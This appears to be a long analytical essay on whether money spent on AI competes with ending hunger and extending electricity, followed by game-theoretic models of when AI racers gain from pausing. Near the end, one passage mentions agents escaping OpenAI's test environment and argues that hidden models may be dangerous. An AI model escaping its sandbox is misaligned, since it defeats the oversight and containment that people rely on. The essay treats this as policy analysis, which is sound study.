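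Electricity is a partial exception, because people pay for it. An IEA plan to bring power to all of Africa by 2035 would cost $15 billion a year, with 45% coming from private investors. An investor choosing between a data centre and a solar company in Tanzania is choosing between AI and electricity. But about 220 million Africans without power couldn't afford even the most basic service once connected, which helps explain why investors and public lenders together committed less than $2.5 billion to new connections in sub-Saharan Africa in 2023. An investor who gave up on data centres would probably not fund these connections without a subsidy.

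### Taxes, subsidies and gifts

Governments can reply that they can tax private money. A 1% tax on the four companies' capital spending would raise a little over $7 billion if it didn't change their plans. The World Food Programme expects to receive just under half of the $13 billion it needs for 2026, so the tax would more than cover the gap, and it would barely slow the AI race. France has a similar tax on airline tickets, which has helped pay for medicines in poor countries since 2006.

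Governments also give AI companies money that could be spent on something else. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the year they buy it. This mostly delays their tax. A company that bought $100 billion of servers would otherwise deduct $20 billion a year for five years. At a tax rate of 21% and an interest rate of 5%, deducting it all at once is worth about $1.9 billion more than spreading it out. On $340 billion of equipment, the benefit would be about as large as the WFP's shortfall.

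Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, which costs Virginia alone more than $1 billion a year. A state that ended its exemption could spend the extra revenue on anything, but it would probably choose its own schools and roads.

So the objection about fungibility fails for public money, but that only partly makes the food campaigners' case. A government that taxed AI would still have to send the proceeds abroad, and one keen to do so could tax almost anything. AI companies are an attractive target because they have so much money, but they don't prevent a willing government from funding the World Food Programme.

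Philanthropists choose more directly how to spend their money. In 2021 the WFP's head, David Beasley, asked Elon Musk for about $6 billion to save 42 million people from famine. Musk offered to sell Tesla shares if the agency could show how it would spend the money, and the agency published a plan. Musk then gave $5.7 billion in shares to his own foundation instead. Two years later, he was building AI at his new company, xAI.

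The closest competition for charitable money may come from people worried about AI. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, pays for both malaria prevention and AI safety research, so money it gives to one can't go to the other. Guterres's $3 billion AI fund could also compete with aid, because a government could pay into it out of its aid budget, whereas Google can't easily turn a data centre into food aid. The $3 billion is nearly half of the WFP's funding shortfall. Whether using aid money this way would be a mistake depends on what AI can do for farmers and clinics.

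### Aid cuts

Aid has fallen sharply while AI spending has risen rapidly. The World Food Programme's funding dropped by about 40% in 2025, according to New Vision, and it plans to reach only about a third of the people in acute hunger. The charity Action Against Hunger told Nutrition Insight that funding cuts had forced it to shed more than 60% of its staff and scale back over 40% of its nutrition sites (*SOFI 2026*, 2026). International public funding for clean energy in the poorest countries fell 11% in 2024, to $3.7 billion, according to the World Bank.

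None of these organisations blames AI, and governments have given other reasons for cutting aid. Britain announced in 2025 that it would cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% to pay for defence. The Trump administration closed the main American aid agency, USAID, the same year, arguing that much of its work didn't serve American interests. The nearest thing to a link with AI is Musk, who was running xAI while he led the cost-cutting drive that dismantled USAID. But he called the agency wasteful and corrupt, and didn't say that AI needed its money.

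The two trends could still be connected, for instance if leaders preoccupied with AI spend less time on hunger, but that would be hard to measure. The British case is a real trade-off, because the government took money from one budget and announced that it would put it in another.

### Why donors leave the work to one another

If ending hunger is affordable and AI isn't preventing it, something else must explain why rich countries don't pay for it. One reason is that food aid is an additive good, so each donor benefits from what the others give and has less reason to give.

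Suppose ten rich countries all want less hunger, partly out of compassion and partly because it means fewer wars and refugees. Each values a dollar of food aid at 20 cents to itself, whoever pays. A country that gives $1 billion gets $200 million of benefit and is $800 million worse off, though the ten together get $2 billion of benefit from its gift. If all ten gave $1 billion, each would get $2 billion of benefit, but any one of them would do better still by keeping its money while the other nine gave. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma, as the Sunday grocers do.

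Donors behave somewhat like this. Von Braun and colleagues point out that Germany was the only G7 country to meet the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. That year Beasley praised the United States and Germany for giving more and urged China, the Gulf states and billionaires "to step up big time" (Fortune, 2023). He doubted that the WFP would get even 40% of the $23 billion it needed. Donors had also fallen short in 2021, when they met only 46% of the world's humanitarian needs, according to Oxfam America.

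But G7 aid for food and rural development rose from $9 billion in 2000 to $24 billion in 2022, whereas pure free riders would give almost nothing. One reason is that donors also get benefits they don't have to share. American law has long required much of the country's food aid to travel on American ships, which pleases shipping companies but wastes money. Von Braun and colleagues cite an estimate that only 35 to 40 cents of each dollar spent on American food aid reached people in need.

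The recent cuts don't fit the theory neatly either. If donors give less when others give more, as Barrett warns, they should have given more when the United States pulled back. Instead, several large donors cut their aid too. Free riding better explains why aid is usually too low than why it fell so suddenly. Pressure on defence budgets and a change in political mood seem more important in explaining the sudden fall.

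The WFP tries to persuade donors that giving is in their own interest. At Davos in January 2026, its representative Rania Dagash-Kamara told business leaders that hunger disrupts the markets they depend on. That may be true, but companies benefit from stable markets whether or not they donate, so each can still leave the others to pay. Cindy McCain, then the WFP's head, addressed governments instead. In *G7 France*, she told G7 leaders that their choices "will decide whether millions of people eat or go hungry". Governments can at least make their own taxpayers contribute and promise to match one another's gifts.

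### The Moon and the mule carts

Americans had a similar argument about the Apollo programme. On 15 July 1969, the day before Apollo 11 took off, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led a group of poor families with mule-drawn wagons to the launch site in Florida. He told Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, that he admired the astronauts but was protesting against a country that could reach the Moon while so many of its people went hungry. Paine replied that he would call off the launch if doing so would end poverty.

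The following year Mary Jucunda, a nun working in Zambia, asked the NASA scientist Ernst Stuhlinger how anyone could spend billions on a voyage to Mars while children starved. Stuhlinger answered that he would gladly pay more tax to feed them, but that cancelling the voyage wouldn't make Congress spend the money on food. He also expected space research to help the hungry in time, for example through satellites that could monitor crops. He illustrated this with a story about a German count who paid a man to grind lenses during a plague. The townspeople were angry, but the work helped lead to the microscope, which did more against disease than the count's alms could have.

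Much of the public sided with Abernathy. The historian Roger Launius, who collected polls from the 1960s, found that most Americans usually thought Apollo wasn't worth its cost. The exception was a poll taken around the time of the landing, in which 53% thought it was. Congress paid for it anyway, largely to beat the Soviet Union.

Later events support Paine and Stuhlinger on one point. While NASA's share of the federal budget fell from more than 4% in 1966 to about 1% in the mid-1970s, American foreign aid also fell as a share of national income. Abernathy's cause did much better at home. The number of Americans receiving food stamps, government vouchers for groceries, rose from about three million when he went to Florida to 15 million by late 1974. Campaigners won this increase by making hunger a political issue in its own right, and there is little sign that they needed NASA's money.

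The case for moving the money was stronger for Apollo than it is for AI. Apollo ran on taxes, which Congress could have spent on food, whereas most AI money belongs to shareholders. Apollo cost $250–300 billion in today's money over its whole life, according to TechRadar, and the four companies will spend more than twice that in 2026 alone. A Moon rocket endangered its crew, but people who fear losing control of AI think it endangers everybody, so they would have reason to oppose the spending even if no one were hungry.

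Stuhlinger's hope about satellites came true. Famine forecasters now use satellite images to spot failing crops months before a harvest. But governments could have paid for those satellites without sending anyone to the Moon. Similarly, the AI tools that help farmers may not need the most powerful models that companies are racing to build.

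## The case that AI is a way to food and electricity

Optimists about AI think it is one of the best investments anyone could make for poor people, because they expect it to speed up science and economic growth. The food campaigners, by contrast, treat money spent on AI as money lost to the poor.

### What the optimists expect

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Amodei published in October 2024, makes the most ambitious version of the case. It describes the five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, roughly a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Amodei hopes for a second Green Revolution, like the one in the twentieth century, when better seeds, fertilisers and pesticides greatly raised harvests. He also imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" who could match the 10% annual growth that several East Asian economies once achieved. New technology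 might add another 10% as it spread through ordinary markets, as mobile phones did in Africa.

Amodei calls this 20% growth a "dream scenario" and says it would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. Income per head in the region is about $2,000 a year. At 20% growth, it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, close to China's level of about $13,000. If the 20% refers to the whole economy and the population keeps growing by 2.5% a year, income per head would be about $9,700 after ten years. Amodei says the dream scenario won't happen by default. He is less confident about growth than about AI's ability to invent things, because corruption and weak institutions hold poor countries back.

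The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) suggests that AI could help developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly improve power supplies, internet access, skills and institutions. UNDP's *The Energy Sprint of the AI Race* (2026) argues that AI could improve access to electricity by forecasting supply and demand, warning engineers before equipment breaks, and helping planners use satellite images to find communities without power. It also lists obstacles, including scarce data and biased algorithms.

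Amodei was writing about AI systems that did not yet exist, while the World Bank and UNDP mostly have in mind tools people can use now. Researchers have started to measure what some of those tools achieve.

### Monsoon forecasts

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana have to decide how much to plant before they know when the monsoon will come. Those who expect it too early may spend money on crops that the season is too short to support, while those who expect it too late may leave good land empty. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* describes a randomised trial of whether a forecast helps. Of 250 villages assigned at random, households in 100 received a forecast about 40 days before the rains, those in 50 received crop insurance instead, and those in the other 100 received neither.

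Forecasters predicted that the monsoon would start at about the average time that year, which was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected it late.

| Rains forecast, compared with what the farmer expected | Land farmed | Farm profit |
|---|---|---|
| Later | −22% | −$341 |
| About the same | no change | no change |
| Earlier | +21% | +$493 |

The lower profits in the first row are for farmers who planted less because they expected a shorter season. There is some evidence that they put more work into businesses off the farm, so the lower profits don't mean that the forecast failed. The profit figures are also imprecise, and severe floods that year make them harder to interpret. Among all households that received the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7%, or about 90 cents a month. The trial covered one season, in which the forecast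 was right. Tests against the past fifty years suggest that it is right about 73% of the time.

*How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that the World Bank credits an AI forecasting system with saving farmers in Telangana as much as $560. J-PAL's account of what appears to be the same trial describes a seasonal forecast from the Potsdam Institute, based on recent advances in weather modelling, and doesn't mention AI. The trial is good evidence that forecasts help farmers, but not that AI was responsible.

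AI produced part of the forecast that India's agriculture ministry texted to 38 million farmers in 2025. Researchers blended two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS, with more than a century of Indian rainfall records. They needed the records because a forecast is useful only if it improves on what a farmer already knows, and any farmer can tell that if the rains haven't come by late June, they are probably close. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from one region on 26 June. The estimated chance of the monsoon starting in the following week was 9% based on the historical average, but 42% based on a model that accounts for the dry weather so far.

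In forecasts several weeks ahead, the AI models alone did not reliably beat this informed guess, but the blend did. Aitken and colleagues measured accuracy partly with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. One week ahead, the blend's score was about 15% better than the informed guess's. The advantage shrank at longer range but remained in forecasts up to four weeks ahead. In 2025 the blend also correctly predicted that the monsoon would stall for nearly three weeks on its way north.

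The benefit to farmers is less certain. Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics who helped lead the project, said the forecasts had probably earned farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spent, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. He made that estimate before the follow-up surveys. India's Press Information Bureau later reported that 31–52% of surveyed farmers had adjusted their sowing or land preparation because of the forecasts. These percentages come from a pilot and can't show how much the forecasts helped farmers.

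Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are a better test of a forecast than one season's harvest. A cautious farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed may harvest less than with ordinary seed if the rain is good, but the purchase was still sensible because the rain could have failed. The argument is sound as long as the forecast is reliable and farmers understand it. But changed decisions don't show how much more people had to eat, so the small Telangana trial is still more informative about hunger. The Indian government seems convinced that AI forecasts are useful, since its weather service launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*).

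### Advice and better seeds

Researchers have also run a randomised trial of Ama Krushi, a service that gives farmers advice by phone. The Indian state of Odisha started it in 2018 and later added AI. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the trial found better farming practices, larger harvests and fewer severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. The service can cost as little as 15 cents per farmer a year, which implies a benefit of roughly $1.35 to $2.25. That is an excellent return, but the amount is too small to lift a family out of hunger, and it's unclear how much of it came from AI. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach pooled earlier trials of phone advice in 2019 and found that it raised harvests by about 4% on average.

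The reported gains from newer AI services are much larger. Virtual Agronomist, a chatbot available in seven African countries, covered 200,000 plots within a year, and its users harvested 1.4 to 1.9 times as much per hectare as neighbours who didn't use it. But the users chose to sign up, and the World Bank warns that they may have been better farmers or had more fertiliser to begin with. In Ethiopia, a programme that gave wheat farmers fertiliser advice for their own plots reported a 38% rise in yields, but the World Bank doesn't describe a randomised comparison. Chatbots can also give bad advice that sounds certain, and a wrong pesticide dose could ruin a family's harvest or make them ill.

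In crop breeding, computers can save time by predicting which plants are worth growing. Breeders measure the yields of a few hundred plants, read their DNA, and fit a model that links the two. They can then choose among new seedlings from their DNA, without waiting for each one to grow. A standard formula gives the improvement per year as

*R* = *i* × *r* × *σ* / *L*,

where *i* is how selective the breeder is, *r* is the accuracy of the choice, *σ* is the amount of useful genetic variation, and *L* is the number of years in a breeding cycle. If the model halves the cycle but is a quarter less accurate than a field test, the crop still improves one and a half times as fast.

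In 2015, Beyene and colleagues reported field trials of this method on maize under drought. The method used fairly simple statistical models, and the resulting hybrids yielded about 7% more than conventionally bred ones. More powerful AI may improve the predictions, but somebody still has to test the plants in fields, and farmers have to be able to afford the seed.

### Electricity

The evidence on electricity consists mostly of demonstrations. At the Peña Blanca hydroelectric plant in Honduras, AI models identified possible faults before the machinery failed, according to the World Bank. AI can also help existing power lines carry more electricity. Lines can carry more on cold, windy days because they stay cooler, but operators often set one cautious limit for all weather. Software that tracks the weather can raise the limit when it's safe. Both uses could reduce power cuts, but the World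 Bank doesn't estimate how many more people have electricity as a result.

Satellite images help planners who have no good map of their own grid. In 2020 Arderne and colleagues used satellite images of night-time lights, together with road maps, to work out where power lines probably ran. Their map was about 75% accurate in the 14 countries where they could check it. They used a route-finding method like the one in a satnav, which needs no large AI model.

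Forecasting demand matters to companies that build small local grids, because they lose money if they build too much. Blodgett and colleagues compared how much electricity Kenyan villagers said in surveys they would use with how much they used once connected. The average error was several times the actual consumption. Assuming that new customers would use as much as existing customers in other villages was far more accurate. AI might do better, but most of the improvement over surveys came from having meter readings.

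AI could lower the cost of electricity without making it affordable for everyone. In a randomised trial in rural Kenya, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram offered households a connection to the grid at different prices. Almost all accepted when it was free, but fewer than a quarter did when it cost $171, less than half the usual price. If AI planning cut the worldwide average of about $410 per connection by 10%, a connection would still cost about $370, and most of the households that refused at $171 would need a subsidy.

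### Which benefits need stronger AI

None of these tools needs superintelligence, and many don't need a large model. The 2025 monsoon forecasts came from openly available models that can run on a desktop computer. Nuru, an app that recognises diseased leaves from a photograph, works on a phone without an internet connection and has proved more accurate than government farm advisers. The World Bank calls such tools "small AI", and its chief economist, Indermit Gill, says developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit.

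People who want a moratorium can also support specialised tools such as weather models. MIRI's draft treaty would allow specialised systems, and training a weather model takes far less computing power than the treaty's limit.

Supporters of the race can reply that competition at the frontier is what makes small AI good and cheap. In 2022, a model needed 540 billion parameters, the internal numbers that store what it has learned, to perform about as well as the first ChatGPT. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion could do it, and the price of using one had fallen from about $20 to a few cents for the same amount of text. A Kenyan service that answers pregnant women's questions in Swahili runs on a model that a charity adapted from Meta's Llama, which Meta had released for anyone to modify. A moratorium wouldn't delete these models, but the treaty's restrictions on research could slow work on better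 ones. That is a real drawback of a halt, though continuing the race doesn't guarantee that companies will keep sharing their work. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020.

Among Amodei's larger promises, an AI finance minister good enough to double a country's growth rate would need much better judgement than existing models have shown. Running whole research programmes to develop self-fertilising wheat or much cheaper solar panels would probably need it too. But nobody knows how much of this work requires a general superintelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, transformed part of biology without being able to do anything else. If specialised systems can do most of the science, the poor would lose much less from a halt limited to superintelligence than Amodei's vision suggests.

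### Hunger when there is food

Better harvests don't prevent every famine. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people starve because they have no means of obtaining enough food, which can happen even when food is plentiful. Sen defined a person's entitlements as everything they could legally obtain with what they have, for example by growing food, working for wages, selling a cow or claiming a state benefit. A famine begins when many people's entitlements don't include enough food.

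A farm labourer who earns *w* a day, finds *d* days of work and pays *p* for a kilogram of rice can buy at most *wd*/*p* kilograms. If the price triples while the wage rises by half, the labourer can buy only half as much, even if the harvest was normal.

Sen thought that many people starved in Bengal in 1943, when two to three million died, because they could not afford food. By his calculation, the food supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and was higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending in Calcutta had pushed up the price of rice much faster than rural wages. Bangladesh had a famine in 1974 even though it had more food per person that year than in the years around it. Floods had left labourers without work. Some economists and historians believe Sen underestimated the shortage in Bengal, but even a real shortage harms landless labourers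 much more than families with full grain stores.

If AI raises a small farmer's harvest, the farmer has more to eat or sell. People who buy food may also gain from lower prices. But a better forecast does little for a labourer who has lost their job, and it can reduce the demand for labour if farmers plant less in response.

Cash would help such a labourer, and AI may help governments decide who should receive it. After Togo's government decided to make emergency payments during the pandemic, it used machine learning on mobile-phone records to choose recipients. Aiken and colleagues found that this missed fewer of the poorest people than the other methods the government was considering, although a complete register of households would have done better. The World Bank found shortcomings in a similar approach in Bangladesh and doesn't consider it ready. In India, a government chatbot called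 Kisan e-Mitra answers farmers' questions about an existing government income payment. It had answered more than 9.3 million questions by December 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau, but that figure doesn't measure how many farmers got money they would otherwise have missed.

AI can do least about hunger caused by war. Sen acknowledged that a theory of legal entitlements doesn't fully cover looting and other uses of force. In 2025 a UN-backed panel confirmed famine in parts of Gaza and Sudan. There had been repeated warnings, and a more accurate forecast would not have got food past the armies blocking it.

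### Who would receive the growth

Optimists can accept Sen's theory and still argue that faster growth is the best way to raise poor people's entitlements, because it brings jobs, higher wages and taxes that can pay for benefits. There is considerable historical evidence for this. In 2002 the economists Dollar and Kraay found that, across 92 countries, the incomes of the poorest fifth rose on average at the same rate as everyone else's. China's growth since 1978 has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty. If AI raised annual growth in poor countries by even a few percentage points for twenty years, it would probably reduce hunger more than any of the farming tools.

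But past growth gave employers a reason to hire poor people. China and its neighbours grew largely by moving farm workers into factories that sold to richer countries. If robots can run those factories more cheaply, the next country may not be able to grow the same way. Amodei acknowledges this problem for countries that haven't yet industrialised and leaves it to economists and policymakers. In Sen's terms, the danger is that many poor people have little to sell except their labour, and their wages can fall even while the economy grows. In Bengal, a boom in the city helped price rural labourers out of the rice market.

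The World Bank's job figures suggest a milder effect from today's AI. It estimates that generative AI, which produces text and images, puts 4.5% of jobs in developing countries at risk, compared with 14.2% in rich ones. AI could make people noticeably more productive in another 16.2% of jobs in developing countries, nearly as large a share as the 18.7% in rich ones. But these are estimates of AI's potential, and the World Bank expects the overall rise in productivity to be much lower in developing countries if they don't adopt more of it. Low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), though they have nearly a tenth of the world's people.

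Projected economic gains show a similar gap. UNDP cites a forecast that AI will add $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030. *Generative AI's environmental footprint poses difficult tradeoffs for agrifood systems*, from the food policy research institute IFPRI, puts the possible productivity gain for African agriculture at $1–3 billion, at most 0.02% of the global figure. The two figures come from different methods, and IFPRI expects a much larger gain if the whole food system is included. Still, a forecast of enormous global growth is very little help in estimating how much of it will reach a farmer in Niger.

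Equal access might not produce equal gains either. In a field experiment by Otis and colleagues, an AI assistant gave advice to small-business owners in Kenya. It made no clear difference on average, but owners who were already doing well did better with it and those who were struggling did worse, apparently because the struggling owners asked for help with harder problems.

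## Whether restraint can serve each racer's own interest

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game depends on what each racer would do if its rivals stopped. Researchers have built several mathematical models to work out when restraint is in a racer's own interest. Their answers differ largely because they make different assumptions about how much a catastrophe would harm the racers and how far one racer can reduce the danger by stopping alone.

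### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrations, not estimates. Two equally capable states each choose to race or pause. Each state that races adds an independent 15% chance of a catastrophe, which would give both states a payoff of −*C*. If there is no catastrophe, a state that raced alone gets 1 and its rival gets 0, while two states that made the same choice remain equals and get 0.5 each. If *C* is 4, the gap between losing the race and a catastrophe is four times the gap between winning and losing.

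A state that races alone gets 0.85 − 0.15*C* on average, and its pausing rival gets −0.15*C*. If both race, they avoid catastrophe with probability 0.85², or about 72%, so each gets 0.36 − 0.28*C*. The table shows what a state gets in each case.

| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.08 | Race, whatever the rival does |
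| *C* = 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.33 | Do the same as the rival |
| *C* = 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.75 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

When *C* is 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 0.08 each, although they could have had 0.50. When *C* is 2.5, they are in a trust game. When *C* is 4, a state would pause even if it knew its rival was racing, because joining in would raise the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 28%.

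The race is a trust game only when *C* is between 2.33 and 2.83. Against a pausing rival, racing is the better choice if 0.85 − 0.15*C* is more than 0.5, which means *C* is below 2.33. Against a racing rival, it is the better choice if *C* is below 2.83.

That band is narrow, and changing the risk moves it without widening it. If each racer added a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 15%, the band for the trust game would run from 9 to 9.5. Two governments that agree on everything except the size of the risk could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to race.

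A trust game may also require a state to be very confident that its rival will pause. At *C* = 2.5, pausing is the better choice only for a state that thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to pause. In the example that Katzke and Futerman used to argue that the race is a trust game, any probability above one in nine (about 11%) was enough.

The band is narrow because each racer in this example adds its own risk, so a state can remove almost half the total risk by pausing alone. If the risk came only from whoever was ahead, pausing alone might achieve much less.

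### Leaders and laggards

Roussel and colleagues assume something closer to that. In their model of two states, the chance of catastrophe depends only on how carefully the winner behaved. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe in exchange for speed, and one that pauses accepts none. They chose 15% by judgement, as a figure between the results of different surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31% in one older survey.

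Four things determine what the states do: the harm a catastrophe would do, the gap in capability between them, the winner's advantage and technological uncertainty. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, when the loser gets nothing. The uncertainty, *σ*, measures how far luck can overcome a lead in the equations, though Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

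Let *ℓ* be a state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice, and let *b* = 0.15/*σ* be the boost from racing. A state whose rival is pausing will pause too if

*C* ≥ (*Wℓ*/0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−*b*)) − 1,

and a state whose rival is racing will still pause if

*C* ≥ (0.85*Wℓ*/0.15) × (*e*^*b* − 1) − 1.

The table works out these conditions for four cases, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1 unless it says otherwise.

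| Rivals | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | *C* below 1.6 | Trust game | *C* above 8.9 |
| Equal, with a smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) | *C* below 0.8 | Trust game | *C* above 5.9 |
| Equal, with more luck (*σ* = 0.2) | *C* below 0.8 | Trust game | *C* above 2.2 |
| Unequal, with the leader 88% likely to win | *C* below 1.4 | Leader pauses, laggard races | *C* above 3.6 |

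Roussel and colleagues call these four outcomes "worlds": Preemption, in which both states race; Trust; Safe Harmony, in which both pause; and Subversion, in which a responsible leader slows down and a laggard tries to overtake it.

For equal rivals, the trust game now applies in a wide range of cases. A state that pauses while an equal rival races has only an 18% chance of winning, so pausing alone cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, compared with a cut from 28% to 15% in the earlier example. The less a state can reduce the risk by pausing alone, the worse a catastrophe would have to be before it did so, and the more it needs an agreement.

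Subversion resembles what many American politicians fear from China. But it requires a clear gap between the rivals, and the best Chinese models are now close to the American ones. In the model, near-equals face either a race or a trust game unless a catastrophe would be very damaging.

An important assumption in the model favors pausing. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without any risk, and gets the prize. This assumption fits a short moratorium that solves the safety problem. Under a halt lasting decades, neither state would get the prize for a long time, and it might be worth much less to the leaders deciding whether to pause.

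### Keeping pace with safety

A single choice between racing and pausing also leaves out the option of adjusting speed over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed whenever they like. The danger depends on how far the frontier, set by the leading firm, is above the safety threshold. The threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, which is between zero and the firms' top speed of one.

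Disaster cannot happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate is the chance per year that disaster happens if it hasn't happened already. This rate stays the same or rises as the frontier advances. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's rises. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β* a year. If both pace, keeping exactly to the threshold, each firm's profit grows at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but neither firm runs any risk.

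Suppose the firms start level on the threshold, discount future profits at rate *r*, and face a constant hazard *h* whenever they go above it. For each dollar of current annual profit, pacing for ever is worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)),

and racing for ever is worth

1 / (*r* + *h* − (*α* − *β*)).

The hazard works like extra discounting, because a firm that may not exist next year cares less about next year's profits. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

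*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

With a discount rate of 0.30, net profit growth of 0.20 and a safety speed of 0.5, pacing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10), or 5 times current profit. Racing is worth 10 times current profit if it is safe, 5 times with a hazard of 0.10 a year, and 3.3 times with a hazard of 0.20. Joint pacing therefore pays the firms at least as well as joint racing when the hazard is 0.10 a year or more. This threshold doesn't depend on the discount rate, which cancels out.

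A hazard of 0.10 a year adds up to a 63% chance of disaster within ten years. With a hazard of 0.05, the chance would be 39%, and both firms would still prefer the race, so they wouldn't sign even a self-enforcing agreement to slow down. Both would be getting what they want at the expense of everyone else who would suffer in a disaster, so the firms wouldn't have a collective action problem between them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms count only their own lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society. A government has more reason than a company to count that harm.

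The two firms may race even when both would prefer to pace, because pacing and racing can both be equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own strategy alone. Under the main theorem, pacing is an equilibrium when the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and racing is one when the hazard is at most (1 − *g*)*α*. If *g* is 0.50, *α* is 0.30 and *β* is 0.10, the cutoffs are 0.10 and 0.15, and pacing and racing are both equilibria at any hazard between them.

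| Hazard per year | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Racing only |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

Below the lower cutoff, permanent pacing breaks down because either firm can do better by racing, whatever its rival does in response. Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a trust game. If each expects the other to pace, both pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race gains nothing by slowing down. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead could slow down until its rival caught up and then start racing again. It would get 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing straight away, and that small difference is enough to keep the race going.

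Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The rival adds no danger until it catches up, so the leader gets a period of complete safety in return for part of its lead.

The theorem is encouraging because neither firm needs a government to make it pace. But its safest outcome assumes that the firms start near the threshold. If they are far above it, they have to pause while safety work catches up, forgoing growth and still facing the danger from the models they have already built. With a hazard of 0.12 and the other numbers above, two level firms would wait about five and a half months at most, and both would do better to race on if safety work needed longer. With a hazard of 0.20, the limit is just over a year and a half. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of alignment research, so this limit could matter in practice.

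Faster safety work reduces the danger and lets firms that pace grow faster, so they give up less by showing restraint. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the hazard needed to make pacing worthwhile would fall from 0.10 to 0.04.

### What secrecy does to restraint

Companies usually know what they are building long before their rivals do. To account for this, Fudenberg and Koh extend the model by letting each firm hide new AI systems for a fixed time before releasing them. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can then race in secret during that time, and will have a lasting lead by the time its rival notices and starts racing too.

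In the numerical example, this makes no difference when the hazard is below 0.10, since the firms won't pace anyway, or above 0.15, since they will pace however long the delay. Between those values, they will pace only if the delay is below a limit, which is about 13 months at a hazard of 0.11 and nearly two and a half years at 0.12. If companies release new models within a few months, secrecy should therefore prevent pacing only when the firms were barely willing to pace. In those cases, evaluators inside the companies could help by reporting progress before release.

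This extension assumes that hidden models are harmless and earn nothing until they are released. The escape of agents from OpenAI's test environment in July is a reason to doubt that hidden models are harmless, and a company can benefit from a model before release by using it to speed up its own research. Secrecy would then hide some of the danger as well as the cheating, so inspections would be more useful than this extension implies.

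In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The paper models why such firms might fail to stop. In the model, stopping is permanent and ends any further danger. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither carries the technology beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. But if firms learn of a stop slowly enough, racing for ever can become an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain.

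Better monitoring can also backfire, because each firm would like to stop second. Suppose each is moderately confident that the other is rational and not a firm that never stops. If monitoring is very slow, a firm might stop without waiting for proof that the other has stopped, because proof would take too long. Somewhat faster monitoring makes waiting tempting, and if both wait, neither stops. Immediate stopping works again only if monitoring is faster still. Partial inspections may therefore not always be better than none, although a pause that firms could reverse would make stopping first less risky.

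Knowing how capable a rival is can be more dangerous than knowing whether it has stopped. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early demonstration of this, using a model in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

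The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when capability can range up to twice what a team could gain by abandoning all its precautions.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
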